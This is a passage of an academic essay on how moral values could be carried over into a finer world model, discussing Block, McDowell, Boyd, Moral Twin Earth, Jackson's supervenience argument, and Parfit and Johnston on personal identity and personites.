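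Block imagined a case where the functional rule and the tissue rule lead to different conclusions. A body looks human from outside, but its head contains a bank of lights connected to the sensory nerves, a set of buttons connected to the motor nerves, and a crowd of tiny men. Each man has one simple task. When a card on the wall shows a particular symbol and a particular light comes on, he presses a particular button and changes the card. Together the men carry out a complete machine table for some actual person, so the body behaves just as that person would. On the functional rule, burning the body's hand is as bad as burning the person's hand, but on the tissue rule the burn causes no pain that counts.

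Block used the example to argue that functionalism is too *liberal*, meaning that it attributes minds to things that lack them. The view that mental states are brain states faces the opposite charge, *chauvinism*, because it denies minds to brainless creatures that may have them. Block argued that no version of functionalism avoids both faults. These faults are also moral risks for an agent with a new world model. A liberal value function may lead it to sacrifice real interests for something that feels nothing, and a chauvinist one may lead it to torture something that feels a great deal.

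Putnam gave a reason to lean towards the functional rule. People judge that an animal is hungry or in pain from its behaviour, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organisation than of similar physical details. This is a good reason to expect psychology to generalise across species, but a weaker guide to the body full of tiny men, because everyone agrees on how that body is organised and disagrees about whether the organisation is enough for pain. It also matters how finely the organisation is described. In Block's toy theory of pain, skin damage causes a state that produces an "ouch" and a state of worry, which wrinkles the brow. It would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that met this description and felt nothing.

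Physicists have had more success extending a concept to new realisers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, temperature corresponds to different microscopic quantities in gases, solids and plasmas, and a vacuum can have a temperature even though it contains no molecules. The caretaker's averaging rule would be useless there. But thermodynamics connects temperature with much else, including the direction of heat flow, so physicists can check a proposed rule for plasmas against how plasmas exchange heat with other things.

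David Lewis thought that pain could similarly be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. He compared it to the winning lottery number, which can be 03 one week and 61 the next without contradiction. Kim later proposed separate laws for each type of physical structure. An agent could likewise build its translation map with one rule for mammals and another for octopuses, but it would need a reason to count the octopus's state as pain. Lewis's reason was that the state plays the same causal role in octopuses as pain does in us, but anyone who accepts the tissue rule denies that this role is enough to make a state matter morally.

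Strong supervenience guarantees that the correct value function assigns a value to Block's strange body, just as Fodor's economic laws would have to cover money that nobody has invented. But we can't learn that value from past cases, or from more cases of the same sort, because both rules fit them all.

### When the old things are missing

So far $p$ has been known. The hospital knew which of its new states counted as "unresponsive under anaesthetic", but not what value to give them. In other cases $p$ itself is in doubt. Before mechanical ventilators, a person's heart and brain stopped working within minutes of each other, so it made little difference which of them doctors used to define death. A ventilator can keep a heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped. A map based on the heart puts this patient in the old state "alive" and a map based on the brain puts them in "dead",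 though the two maps agree about nearly everyone who died before ventilators came into use.

In the extreme case, no state of the new model corresponds to any state of the old one. For example, the people of a village might believe that spirits live in a nearby grove and that it is wrong to disturb them. Their old model has two states for the grove, *spirits at peace* and *spirits disturbed*, worth 10 and −10. They then adopt a biology in which the grove contains only trees, fungi and birds. Their value function $V$ is unchanged, but it applies only to the two old states, and no arrangement of trees, fungi and birds is either of them. There is therefore no map $p$ from the new states to the old ones, and no composite $V \circ p$ to evaluate.

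The villagers could make up a map that counts the spirits as at peace whenever nobody has recently felled a tree, and it could match every judgement they have ever made about the grove. Block shows why a match of this kind proves little. Someone who shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice can pair the bucket's two successive physical configurations with the two states of a simple counting machine. The pairing fits everything that happened, but the bucket is not a counting machine, because it would not have responded correctly to a different input. A system that realises the machine has to match what would have happened as well as what did. Similarly, if the villagers believed that the spirits would forgive a woodcutter who apologised, something in the grove would have to change when a woodcutter apologises. De Blanc's algorithm for agents in this position looks for the closest available match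 between the two models, but even the closest match may be poor.

A moral realist need not be troubled by any of these cases. If the old values don't fit the new states, the realist can say the old valuation was mistaken. Nobody in the village ever wronged a spirit, because there were no spirits. One of the two rules about pain is false, and it was false before anyone thought of tiny men. An operation on an aware patient was always worth −900, and the hospital's figure was correct only as an average. On this view, the agent should have been looking for $M$ all along, not trying to preserve $V$.

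This reply is consistent, and it explains why translation can fail even though every state has a correct value. But it leaves the agent with less evidence. An agent has no direct access to $M$, and it learned most of what it believes about $M$ by judging situations as its old model described them. The doctors could correct one old value because they trusted another, the value of surgery on a conscious patient. The villagers may be able to do the same if they already have views about trees and birds. An agent whose new physics removed nearly all of its old categories at once would have the most values to correct and far fewer trusted ones to reason from.

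## Whether the mapping can be identified or written down, 1981–2011

Kim's derivation proves that some list of base descriptions covers exactly the wrong acts, but it doesn't show that the descriptions follow any pattern. If all and only the wrong acts harmed someone without consent, an agent could replace the list with that rule and apply it to acts nobody had yet described. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell suggested that there may be no such rule behind our moral words.

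### Cruelty and tact

McDowell imagined listing the things a moral word applies to and describing each in non-moral terms. He thought that, however long the list, those terms might provide no way of "grouping just such items together". Philosophers now call such a concept *shapeless*. What its instances have in common is itself evaluative. Margaret Little's example is cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a spinal tap, which hurts, usually isn't. Roberts (2011) uses the example of tact in *Shapelessness and the Thick*. A guest can be tactful by slipping quietly out of a conversation, or by staying in it and drawing attention to themselves. Interrupting is normally rude, but it is tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder.

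Supervenience requires two interruptions that are exactly alike to be either both tactful or both not tactful, but it doesn't require tactful acts to resemble one another in any non-evaluative way. A function $M$ from fine states to moral values can therefore exist even if the states it maps to "wrong" follow no visible pattern. Shapelessness is a stronger condition than multiple realizability. Animals differ enormously in their molecules, but Roberts points out that a non-evaluative property still unites them, that of being an animal.

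McDowell was arguing against Hare and J. L. Mackie. On his reading, both thought that people who call something cruel are reacting to a feature a neutral observer could also detect. If so, an outsider could learn to predict a community's use of "cruel" without sharing any of its concerns. McDowell doubted this, and he didn't think inventing a neutral word for the feature would help, because people might be able to learn the new word only through "cruel". Roberts argues that McDowell meant the point to cover "good" and "wrong" as well as more specific words like "tactful".

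Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes two versions of the shapelessness claim. The first says that the *meaning* of a moral word contains no neutral rule, and the second says that no neutral rule fits the word at all. The first is easy to accept, and Moore's open question argument already supported it. Only the second would prevent anyone from writing the mapping down in a short form, and Väyrynen finds no positive argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. If utilitarianism is true, the second version is false, because right acts then share a property that we can describe without moral terms. Whether rightness is shapeless therefore depends on which moral theory is correct, and supervenience does not settle that.

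Väyrynen also denies that shapelessness is special to values. The usual evidence for it is that outsiders can't extend a word to new cases from its old ones, and this seems just as true of "painful". Biologists' terms for bodily structures may be similar, because removing a gene can leave a structure's development unchanged if other genes do the same work, while removing a few cells can severely disrupt it. Väyrynen concludes that shapelessness has few special consequences for ethics. But if "painful" is shapeless too, that is a problem for someone with a new world model, because pain is one of the base properties they would most need to find.

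### Goodness as a cluster of needs

People can track a property even if it has no definition. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, took health and biological species as models. Members of a species share many features of body and behaviour, though individuals often lack some of them. Something, such as interbreeding, keeps these features together. Boyd calls this a *homeostatic property cluster*, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady.

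Boyd, a naturalist, proposed that goodness is a cluster of this sort. Human beings have physical and medical needs, and probably also need love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and recreation. In moderation, the things that satisfy these needs support one another. Social arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold them together. An act is good to the extent that it fosters these goods or the arrangements that sustain them. Boyd thinks goodness is probably a physical property, but denies that it must therefore be definable in the vocabulary of physics.

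On Boyd's view, the word "good" refers to this cluster because of a causal connection. Roughly, a word refers to a property if the property influences how people use the word in ways that tend over time to make what they say approximately true of it. A community can therefore refer to something it badly misunderstands. Newtonians were talking about mass even though they were wrong about space and time, and biologists before Darwin were talking about species even though most of them thought God had designed each one directly.

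Boyd's account comes closer to a method than anything in supervenience does. Someone with a new world model could investigate what had been regulating the use of "good" all along and then describe it, without first defining goodness in the new terms. Boyd expects the investigation to be slow and partly historical. He argues, for instance, that people could see how morally peculiar slavery was only after they had learned from the first experiments with democracy.

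The investigation could also go wrong. In the sixteenth century people spoke of the divine right of kings, and the interests of kings seem to have regulated that piece of moral language. Boyd replies that the doctrine could serve those interests only because talk of rights was connected elsewhere with the needs of ordinary people. That is plausible, but an investigator then has to decide which uses of a word to trust, because someone who studied only the speeches of courtiers would identify the wrong property.

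On Boyd's account, the mapping $M$ may also have gaps. When one species splits into two, some intermediate populations don't definitely belong to either, and a sharper definition would misrepresent how evolution works. Boyd expects the same of goodness, so some moral questions may have no answer even when all the facts are known. A finer world model would describe the borderline cases in more detail, but it wouldn't supply the missing values.

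### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that if Boyd is right about how words get their reference, different communities investigating their own moral words might find different properties. This, they argued, counts against Boyd's theory. They adapted a thought experiment of Putnam's, in which a distant planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. The planet's inhabitants call this liquid "water", but their word refers to something different from ours, so they don't contradict us when they say "water is not H₂O".

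In the moral version, as *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* presents it, people on one planet apply "good" to the options that maximise overall happiness, and people on the other apply it to options they can will as a universal law. On both planets the word guides deliberation in the same way, and people resent anyone who violates their standard. If someone can save five people only by pushing a bystander off a bridge to his death, visitors from the first planet will call pushing him good, and their hosts on the second will call it wrong.

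If different properties regulate the two words, Boyd's theory predicts that both parties are speaking truly and disagree no more than speakers on the two planets did about water. Most people think the two parties plainly disagree, and Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words don't work as Boyd thinks. *Troubles on moral twin earth* (Horgan and Timmons 1992) makes this part of a wider complaint, close to Blackburn's, that we can explain why mental properties supervene on physical ones but realists cannot explain why moral properties supervene on anything.

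The happiness rule and the universal-law rule both satisfy strong supervenience, and Boyd's theory was supposed to determine which of them our word "good" picks out. It may do so, but on the same theory the other planet's word "good" picks out a different rule. If both communities adopted the same new physics and translated their moral words into it without error, they would still end up with different value functions.

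A naturalist can question whether the story is possible as told. Boyd says that we recognise a foreign word as a moral one partly by its connection with human goods and harms. If the people of the second planet are human and share our needs, those needs should influence their use of "good" too, whatever philosophy they profess. The same cluster might then regulate both words, and one of the two communities would be wrong about the bridge. This reply preserves the disagreement, but it works only for creatures with similar needs.

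Other naturalists accept the prediction. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), several critics advise realists to concede, despite our intuitions, that the speakers don't disagree. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, agrees with Boyd and Timothy Williamson that such cases don't refute realism. Both communities can be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's opinions, and only which property each word picks out depends on the speakers.

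Clarke-Doane thinks the main problem comes afterwards. Let "ought*" be the other planet's word. We could know everything about what we ought to do and what we ought* to do, and still have to decide whether to push the man. A perfect theory of reference would tell us which property our own word picks out, but knowing that doesn't seem to help us decide. Clarke-Doane also doubts that it would help if one of the properties were more *natural*, meaning that it marked a deeper division in reality, and borrows a counterexample from Matti Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favourites all contain a particular chemical element. That community's word marks the deeper division, but we wouldn't conclude that the community has better taste in food.

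A realist can answer that no further question remains, because knowing what one ought to do is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if settling is a fact, the other planet has its own version of it, and if it is a commitment, something other than knowledge has closed the question. Either way, an agent that has identified the mapping its own words pick out still has to decide whether to act on it.

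### From supervenience to identity

Frank Jackson tried to settle what moral properties are without any theory of how moral words get their reference. His argument, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), begins much as Kim's derivation did. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Two possible acts with all the same natural properties are either both right or both not right.
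2. Every possible right act has a complete natural description, which includes its relations to everything else in its world. Call these descriptions $D_1, D_2, D_3$ and so on, perhaps without end.
3. So, by 1, an act in any possible world is right exactly when it is $D_1$ or $D_2$ or $D_3$ …
4. Being $D_1$ or $D_2$ or $D_3$ … is a natural property, because an act has it just by fitting a natural description.
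5. If two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property.
6. Therefore rightness is a natural property.

Step 1 depends on what the base includes. Jackson characterised the base as the properties that descriptive words pick out. Nicholas Sturgeon raised a difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if our language is limited, two situations might share everything our descriptive words can express and still differ morally. The hospital's records had this limitation when they used one entry for both unconscious and aware patients. So step 1 is safe only for a vocabulary that misses nothing of moral importance, and nobody can be sure of having one. Jackson also compared whole worlds rather than individual acts. Suikkanen compares acts instead, because Williamson has argued that the version about whole worlds is too weak to yield step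 3.

Steps 2 and 3 follow Kim's derivation and are as sound as it is.

Step 4 is more doubtful. Each $D$ combines natural properties, but whether an endless series of such combinations adds up to another natural property depends on what "natural" means. If a natural property is any that we can specify in natural vocabulary, even if the description is endless, then step 4 is true by definition. But many naturalists also require the property to play a part in scientific explanation. Being either a badger or a thunderstorm is a combination of natural properties, but nobody would look for its causes or effects. Boyd's cluster passes this stricter test because its parts sustain one another. If McDowell is right, Jackson's series may have no such unity. Some critics, including Graham Oddie and Brad Majors, think that even if the long description fits exactly the right acts, the property it picks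 out may be a moral one.

Non-naturalists, including Derek Parfit, have mostly attacked step 5. They point to pairs of properties that seem different although nothing could have only one of them, such as being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4. Elliott Sober imagined one machine that reacts to closed figures with straight sides and another that reacts to anything with three angles. Every triangle sets off both, but Sober argued that it sets off the first by having three sides and the second by having three angles, so these must be two properties. Jackson still thought that each pair was a single property under two names, and he worried that his critics would have to accept absurdly many properties.

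Suikkanen doubts that trading examples will resolve this. Step 5 would follow if a property were just a function that picks out a set of things in each possible world, since properties with the same instances in every world would then be the same function. But then a random selection of things from every world would also be a property. Anyone who rejects this view of properties can say that rightness and Jackson's disjunction differ in what they are like. When an act is right because it made people happy, that feature makes it right and most of its other features are irrelevant, whereas all of its natural features contribute equally to its fitting a complete description. Suikkanen concludes that the argument gives non-naturalists no independent reason to change their position, because it persuades only people who already hold a controversial view of properties.

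Campbell Brown published a version in 2011 that needs neither the appeal to descriptive language nor step 5. Brown holds that the role of properties is to distinguish possibilities from one another. By supervenience, any two possibilities that differ morally also differ in their descriptive properties. A moral property that was not itself descriptive would therefore distinguish no possibilities that descriptive properties didn't already distinguish, and Brown argues that we should not believe in properties that are redundant in this way. This argument is simpler than Jackson's, but a non-naturalist can deny that distinguishing possibilities is the only role properties have. Rightness might matter because it gives people reasons to act, even if it never distinguishes possibilities that are otherwise the same.

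The outcome of this dispute matters little for carrying values into a new world model. A value function depends only on which states are right, and the argument adds nothing about that after step 3. Someone who accepts step 5 and someone who rejects it could give every state exactly the same value. The caretaker's temperature is also redundant in Brown's sense once the positions and velocities of all the molecules are given, but the caretaker still had to learn the averaging rule.

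Suikkanen mentions a related argument by Allan Gibbard that makes the gap easier to see. Gibbard imagines a person who has decided what to do in every possible situation: act $A_1$ in circumstances $C_1$, act $A_2$ in $C_2$, and so on. For this person, an act is what one ought to do exactly when it has the natural property of being $A_1$ in $C_1$, or $A_2$ in $C_2$, and so on through the plan. The same holds for any complete plan, including a monstrous one.

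### Learning from a few cases

Jackson thought rightness was more than a list. With Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, he argued in 2000 that right acts must share a pattern that we could in principle describe in non-moral terms. Children learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. They have only non-moral information about any act, such as who did what and who cried. If right acts had nothing non-moral in common, the examples would give children no basis for applying the word to new cases.

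Suppose, for illustration, that 30 yes-or-no features describe an act completely. There are then 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible descriptions. A person who has learned the correct verdict on 10,000 of them has covered about one in 107,000. If every way of labelling the rest remains possible, those 10,000 verdicts don't help with the next case, because for each labelling in which the new act is right, there is another that differs only in that the act is wrong. Suppose instead that rightness depends on just three of the 30 features. There are 4,060 ways to choose the three and 256 ways to label their eight combinations, which gives at most 1,039,360 rules. If each new verdict eliminated half of the remaining rules, 20 verdicts would be enough to identify the correct one.

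The main opponents of this argument are *particularists*, who deny that moral judgement depends on general principles and think that a feature which counts in favour of one act can count against another. In Simon Kirchin's example, it might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a child who badly wants it, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share it. The complications could go on indefinitely. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, and Little both hold that people can learn moral words without a non-moral pattern. On their view, a child who learns "cruel" picks up a real similarity, but it is a moral one that she needs some grasp of cruelty to notice.

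The numbers refute only the idea that moral verdicts are scattered at random, which no particularist believes. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a good point about the information. A competent judge of cruelty uses a finite brain to reach verdicts on new cases from non-moral facts, so some finite procedure must lead from the facts to the verdicts, even if nobody can state it. Dancy could accept this but deny that the procedure is the pattern his opponents wanted. It might be little more than a description of the judge's brain. It would reproduce the judge's mistakes too, and it need not correspond to anything that cruel acts share apart from their cruelty.

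Even if the particularists are right, some general guidance may still be possible. Väyrynen points out that shapelessness is compatible with several separate principles of the form "all else being equal, acts of this kind are wrong", so long as the kinds have nothing non-moral in common.

### A list of whole worlds

Someone who has just adopted a new world model could not use Jackson's disjunction as a guide, even if they had the entire list. To look up an act, they would need its complete description, which no agent has ever had.

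Past cases wouldn't help them fill in missing entries either. Supervenience requires exact duplicates to get the same verdict, but no two actual acts have the same complete description unless the universe is perfectly symmetrical. Even two operations in the same hospital take place at different times and stand in different relations to everything around them. Each act therefore has its own entry on the list, and a surgeon who knew the moral value of every operation ever performed could not read off the value of the next.

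The list also has to be written in the terms of one of the models. If it uses the old model's terms, it doesn't include the new model's states, so the agent can't use it without a translation map. If it uses the new model's terms, somebody must already have decided which of the new states are right, which is the problem the agent was trying to solve.

If the right acts follow a pattern, such as maximising happiness or fostering Boyd's cluster of needs, an agent could ignore the list and look for happiness or those needs in the new model. That search may be hard, but the agent would know what it was looking for. If there is no such pattern, the agent has to understand each new situation well enough to judge it separately. For example, a complete record of the particles in a house might cover a party to which the hosts forgot to invite a friend. Before anyone could see the cruelty, they would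 have to work out from the particles that there was a party, that there was a friend, and that the friend would mind. McDowell's outsider could have the whole record and not know that any of this was worth working out.

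## Persons and their parts: Parfit and Johnston, 1984–2022

Someone looking for the uninvited friend in a record of particles would have to know which particles make up one person and how long that person lasts. Many of our values depend on this. A promise binds whoever made it, punishment should fall on whoever committed the crime, and people save for old age because they expect to reach it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit, a non-naturalist about morality, argued that a finer description of persons should change what we value about our own survival.

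### Survival without identity

Parfit defended *reductionism*, which Hidalgo (2024) describes in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?* as the view that a person is nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of physical and mental events. On this view, no further fact, such as a fact about a soul, makes someone the same person from one year to the next. Many people believe instead that they are something separate from their bodies and experiences, such as a soul.

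Parfit explained survival by a relation he called *R*, which combines psychological connectedness and continuity. *Connectedness* consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering one's seventh birthday party or carrying out a plan made the day before. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can link an old woman to a child whose life she has forgotten. On Parfit's account, a future person is Clara if R connects that person with Clara now, R has the right kind of cause, and R doesn't also connect Clara with a second future person, which Parfit called branching.

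A thought experiment shows why Parfit needed the condition about branching. A surgeon transplants the two halves of Clara's brain into two bodies just like hers, and both patients wake up with her memories and character. Clara doesn't seem to have died, because people can survive with half a brain. We have no reason to identify her with one patient rather than the other, and she can't be both, since they are two people. Parfit concluded that the question of what happened to Clara has no answer. Similarly, if a chess club splits into one that meets on Tuesdays and one that meets on Wednesdays, we can know everything that happened without deciding whether the old club still exists.

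Parfit also thought that division would be about as good for Clara as ordinary survival, because R connects her with both patients. If so, R is what matters, and identity matters only because it normally comes with R. Nobody has divided this way, so a value function that rewards identity and one that rewards R can assign the same value to every life so far. They assign different values to Clara's division, much as the functional and tissue rules for pain gave different results for Block's body full of tiny men.

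### The argument from below

Mark Johnston, whom Hidalgo considers Parfit's most influential critic, attributed a more general argument to him and called it the *argument from below*:

1. Personal identity just consists in other facts, such as facts about physical and psychological continuity.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter.
3. So personal identity can't matter. Only the facts that it consists in can.

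Step 2 would be useful to anyone with a new world model, because they could move a thing's value to whatever the model showed it consists in. But Johnston argued that this rule would destroy all value. Suppose that every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles and their paths through space and time. No quark or electron matters in itself, so by step 2 nothing else matters either, including pain. Johnston rejected step 2 and held that a constituted fact can have a value that is not "a simple sum or upshot" of the values of its constituents. For example, a painting can be valuable in itself even if its paint and canvas are valuable only because they make up the painting.

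A defender of step 2 could reply that Johnston moves too quickly from single particles to all of them. The caretaker can compute a temperature from a whole collection of molecules, though no single molecule has one. Facts about a great many particles might similarly matter together because they amount to someone in pain. This reply avoids the conclusion that nothing matters, but it also undermines Parfit's own conclusion, since R and the absence of branching could then matter together because they amount to Clara's survival. Parfit would have to rely instead on the example of division, and on our sense that the existence of a second patient can't turn something as good as survival into something as bad as death.

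Supervenience doesn't create the difficulty, because it can hold even if no particle has any value. The function $M$ takes a whole arrangement as its input and need not be a sum over the parts.

### Copses and oracles

Parfit conceded that step 2 is false as a general rule, but thought it held where the connection between two levels is purely conceptual. If you know that a small group of trees is growing on a hill, and someone tells you that there is a copse there, you learn only another way to describe what you already knew. Parfit thought personal identity was similar. If an oracle told Clara every fact about her physical and psychological continuity over the next ten years, and Clara then asked whether she would still exist, the oracle could only redescribe those facts. The connection between particles and people is not purely conceptual, because we could know everything about the particles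 that compose a man called Sam and still learn a great deal about him from biology and psychology. The restricted rule therefore applies to personal identity but not to pain, and it doesn't lead from physics to the conclusion that nothing matters.

Johnston answered that nobody can establish reductionism about persons just by reflecting on concepts, since Parfit himself had said that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted in favour of souls. Hidalgo thinks this answer succeeds, but Parfit could make the conceptual claim conditional. Whether souls exist is a question about the world, like whether there are trees on the hill. If there are no souls, it may still be a conceptual truth that someone who knows all about Clara's continuity has nothing left to learn about her survival.

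Kowalczyk (2022) raises a harder objection in *Johnston versus Johnston*. All the facts about bodily and mental continuity seem compatible with there being no lasting persons, so something must connect those facts with the existence of persons. It can't just be the way we use the word "person", because words don't bring new things into existence. Defenders of Parfit can reply that a person, like a copse, is not a new thing in the relevant sense. Whether the restricted rule succeeds therefore depends on an unsettled question about what it takes for something to exist.

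Even if the restricted rule is right, it would be of limited help in moving values to a new world model. It applies only where anyone who understands both descriptions can already match them, as with trees and copses. The hard cases are those like pain and particles, and Parfit's defence depends on not applying the rule to them.

Hidalgo prefers a more radical way to save Parfit's conclusion. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* draws on Mark Siderits's reading of Buddhist philosophy, on which persons and all other composite things are useful fictions. Statements about them can be true by convention, but they don't describe how reality ultimately is. Early Buddhists held that what we call a person consists of elements such as material form and consciousness. Since consciousness is one of these elements, a Buddhist reductionist can look for value at the lowest level of reality, which contains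 more than particles. But anyone who thought that only particles were ultimately real would still face Johnston's problem.

### Arguing from above

Johnston also questioned the direction of Parfit's reasoning. Suppose a machine on Earth scans and destroys a man's body, and a machine on Mars uses the information to build a replica with all his memories and intentions. R connects the man with the replica, but its cause is a scanner rather than a brain. Parfit thought the cause of R was trivial in itself, so if survival depends on that cause, survival can't be what matters.

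As Kowalczyk recounts, Johnston replied in 1992 that we should "argue from above". A continuing brain may be unimportant in itself, but it is very important if we can't survive without one. Kowalczyk thinks we reason like this elsewhere. Suppose pain turned out to be the firing of one type of nerve fibre, and a second type differed from it only in having an insulating sheath. The sheath seems trivial, but if it makes the difference between pain and no pain, we should care a great deal which fibres are firing.

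Parfit's valuation of the machine and Johnston's can both satisfy supervenience, because each can give the same value to any two trips that are alike in every physical and psychological respect. Someone who follows Parfit will treat the trip to Mars as roughly as good as a safe journey, and someone who follows Johnston's argument can treat it as a death. The first derives the value of survival from its constituents, while the second values the constituents because they make survival possible. One could also value survival and its constituents independently, as a person might value a violin for its wood and for its sound, and supervenience would still hold.

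### Lives within a life

In papers published in 2016 and 2017, Johnston raised a different problem about persons and their constituents. Eric Olson had described much the same problem in 2010. It arises most clearly on *worm theory*, which David Lewis defended. On this theory a person has different parts at different times, as a road has different parts at different places. The briefest parts are *person-stages*. A person is a series of stages related to one another by R, and the series is *maximal*, meaning that it isn't part of a longer series of this kind. A *personite* is a series of stages related in the same way that isn't maximal, such as the part of a woman's life from her tenth birthday to her thirtieth.

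Worm theory implies that there are very many personites. Suppose, to keep the numbers manageable, that they begin and end only when a month does. A life of $n$ months then contains $n(n+1)/2$ unbroken runs of months, one of which is the person. An 80-year life has 960 months, so it contains 461,279 personites. (Johnston counts only those long enough to develop a personality, which excludes the very shortest.)

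None of this would matter if personites had no more moral importance than months do. Johnston argued that they have as much as persons, roughly as follows:

1. For every personite, there could have been a person exactly like it in all intrinsic respects.
2. If two things are exactly alike in all intrinsic respects, then either both have moral status or neither does.
3. Every person has moral status.
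4. So every personite has moral status.

As in Moore, a thing's *intrinsic* properties depend only on the thing itself. Someone might accept the first premise after comparing the part of a man's life that ends at midnight on his fortieth birthday with a man in another possible world who lives exactly the same forty years and dies at that moment. The second man is a person, with all the rights of one. The part of the first man's life differs from him only in that more stages follow it.

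Johnston's main example is Mark, who is going to spend three months in Budapest. He takes a month-long intensive course in Hungarian beforehand, hates it, and is glad of it once he can talk to people there. Let the course cost him 20 units of well-being and add 60 to his trip. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Course | Budapest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | −20 | +60 | +40 |
| Personite that ends with the course | −20 | none | −20 |
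| Personite that begins with the trip | none | +60 | +60 |

It would be wrong for Mark to make another person study for a month just so that he could enjoy a holiday. If the personite that ends with the course has the same moral status as a person, Mark seems to wrong it in the same way. There are many such personites. If Mark has just turned 30 when the course begins, and personites begin only at the start of a month, 361 of them end with the course, one for each month he has lived by the time it ends.

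The same reasoning implies that many ordinary acts are wrong. Noonan's *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* mentions going to the dentist, making a child do homework, and putting a fat dog on a strict diet. Punishment looks unjust too, because some of the personites in prison began to exist after the crime.

Adding up everyone's welfare doesn't solve the problem if each personite counts separately. Month $k$ of an $n$-month life belongs to every run of months that starts in or before month $k$ and ends in or after it, and there are $k(n-k+1)$ such runs. In a 960-month life, the first month belongs to 960 runs and month 480 belongs to 230,880. A headache at 40 would therefore count about 240 times as much as an equally bad one in the first month of life. A utilitarian can avoid this by counting each headache once, however many things have it. Johnston accepts that a simple hedonism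 of this kind escapes the problem, because on that view only the amount of pleasure and pain matters, not whose it is. But most people think it also matters whose it is, and so that Mark pays for his own holiday.

### Moral status and its surroundings

The second premise of Johnston's argument is a supervenience thesis with a narrow base. Let $I(x)$ be everything intrinsic to $x$ and $S(x)$ its moral status. Johnston needs

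$$I(x) = I(y) \;\Rightarrow\; S(x) = S(y).$$

Most versions of moral supervenience use a wider set of base properties, $B(x)$, which includes $x$'s relations to everything around it. On these versions, if $B(x) = B(y)$, then $S(x) = S(y)$. But the personite and the man who dies at forty differ in $B$, because only the personite has later stages attached to it. The wider thesis therefore allows either that both have moral status or that only the man does.

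There are good reasons to want a narrow base. Kowalczyk quotes Johnston's suggestion that people overcame racism and sexism by appealing to intrinsic similarities between those they protected and those they excluded. Moral status also seems unlike the status of being the world's best table-tennis player, which a person can lose when someone else improves. Dorr and Hawthorne (2024), in *Personites, Plenitude, and Intrinsicality*, report a related premise of Johnston's, that a being's moral status "does not partly supervene on" what happens after it has ceased to exist. It would be odd, for example, if a man's rights at forty depended on whether his life continued at forty-one.

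Kowalczyk replies that the narrow thesis would cause trouble even for cats. All of a cat named Tibbles except the tail could have an exact duplicate that was a tailless cat. If being a cat is intrinsic and exact duplicates always share intrinsic properties, then Tibbles without the tail is already a second cat. The same reasoning about whiskers and paws would give one owner hundreds of cats. Nobody accepts that conclusion, so the argument must have a flaw, and that flaw has nothing to do with ethics or time.

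Kowalczyk proposes an exception for parts, on which duplicates share an intrinsic property unless one of them is part of something larger that also has it. A personite is part of a person who has moral status, so the argument no longer shows that the personite has it too. The exception still allows one being with moral status to exist inside another. For example, Johnston imagines onion-like creatures whose 21 layers each have their own conscious life, and we could still recognise the layers' moral status on other grounds.

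Kowalczyk admits that this exception may not be quite right. One problem is the property of being a *short-lived* person. A man who dies at forty has this property, and his duplicate is the first forty years of someone who lives to ninety. The longer life is not short-lived, so the exception doesn't apply and the personite would count as a short-lived person. Kowalczyk suggests a revised exception, which also covers parts of anything that *could* have had the property, but leaves open whether a better one exists.

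Dorr and Hawthorne keep the second premise and reject the first. They count being a particular thing as an intrinsic property. Their argument can be illustrated with an object that shares all of Mark's matter but can't exist after his first arrival in Budapest. If Mark died on the way, he and the object would occupy the same places throughout their existence. They would still be two things, because Mark could have arrived and the object couldn't. Dorr and Hawthorne conclude that the object could never have been a person, so no possible person is intrinsically just like it. Their reply requires that two things can coincide for their whole existence, which Lewis's worm theory does not allow. They agree that Johnston's arguments are a serious problem for worm theories on which personites think and feel.

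These replies show how the personite problem depends on the choice of base, but they don't explain why whole persons should be what matters. Register (2023) tries to explain this in *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*. Register accepts that personites exist and have our thoughts and feelings, but argues that something has our kind of moral status only if it is the object of a pattern of self-concern. People recoil when they stub a toe, dread next week's speech and stay angry about an old insult. These attitudes are about someone who was insulted and will give the speech, not about a personite that began last March or will end at midnight.

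Register compares a statue with the clay that composes it. The two have the same shape and mass, but only the statue is a work of art. Similarly, a personite and a person could be exact duplicates in shape, mass and mental life while only one of them is the object of anyone's self-concern. Register therefore rejects Johnston's second premise. This account makes moral status depend on attitudes, but a moral realist need not object, since these are attitudes people have towards themselves and not judgements about what is right.

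The account has some surprising consequences. Suppose a woman doesn't care now what happens to her if she develops severe dementia, but will care at 60. Register allows that two morally important beings may overlap at 60, with different interests in what happens later. Animals are harder to fit into the account. Register suggests that pain and fear are simpler versions of self-concern, but a dog's fear may not be specific enough to distinguish the whole dog from a dog-like thing that ends next week.

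### Whether personites exist

Noonan looks for a way to avoid personites altogether. Many philosophers are *endurantists*, who think a person is wholly present at each moment and has no parts spread out in time. Johnston argued that endurantists still have to accept personites unless they believe in souls or something similar. He reasoned that other communities could use a stricter concept of a person, on which someone ceases to exist after a smaller psychological change than ours allows. These communities would not be mistaken about anything, so the shorter-lived "persons" they talk about must exist.

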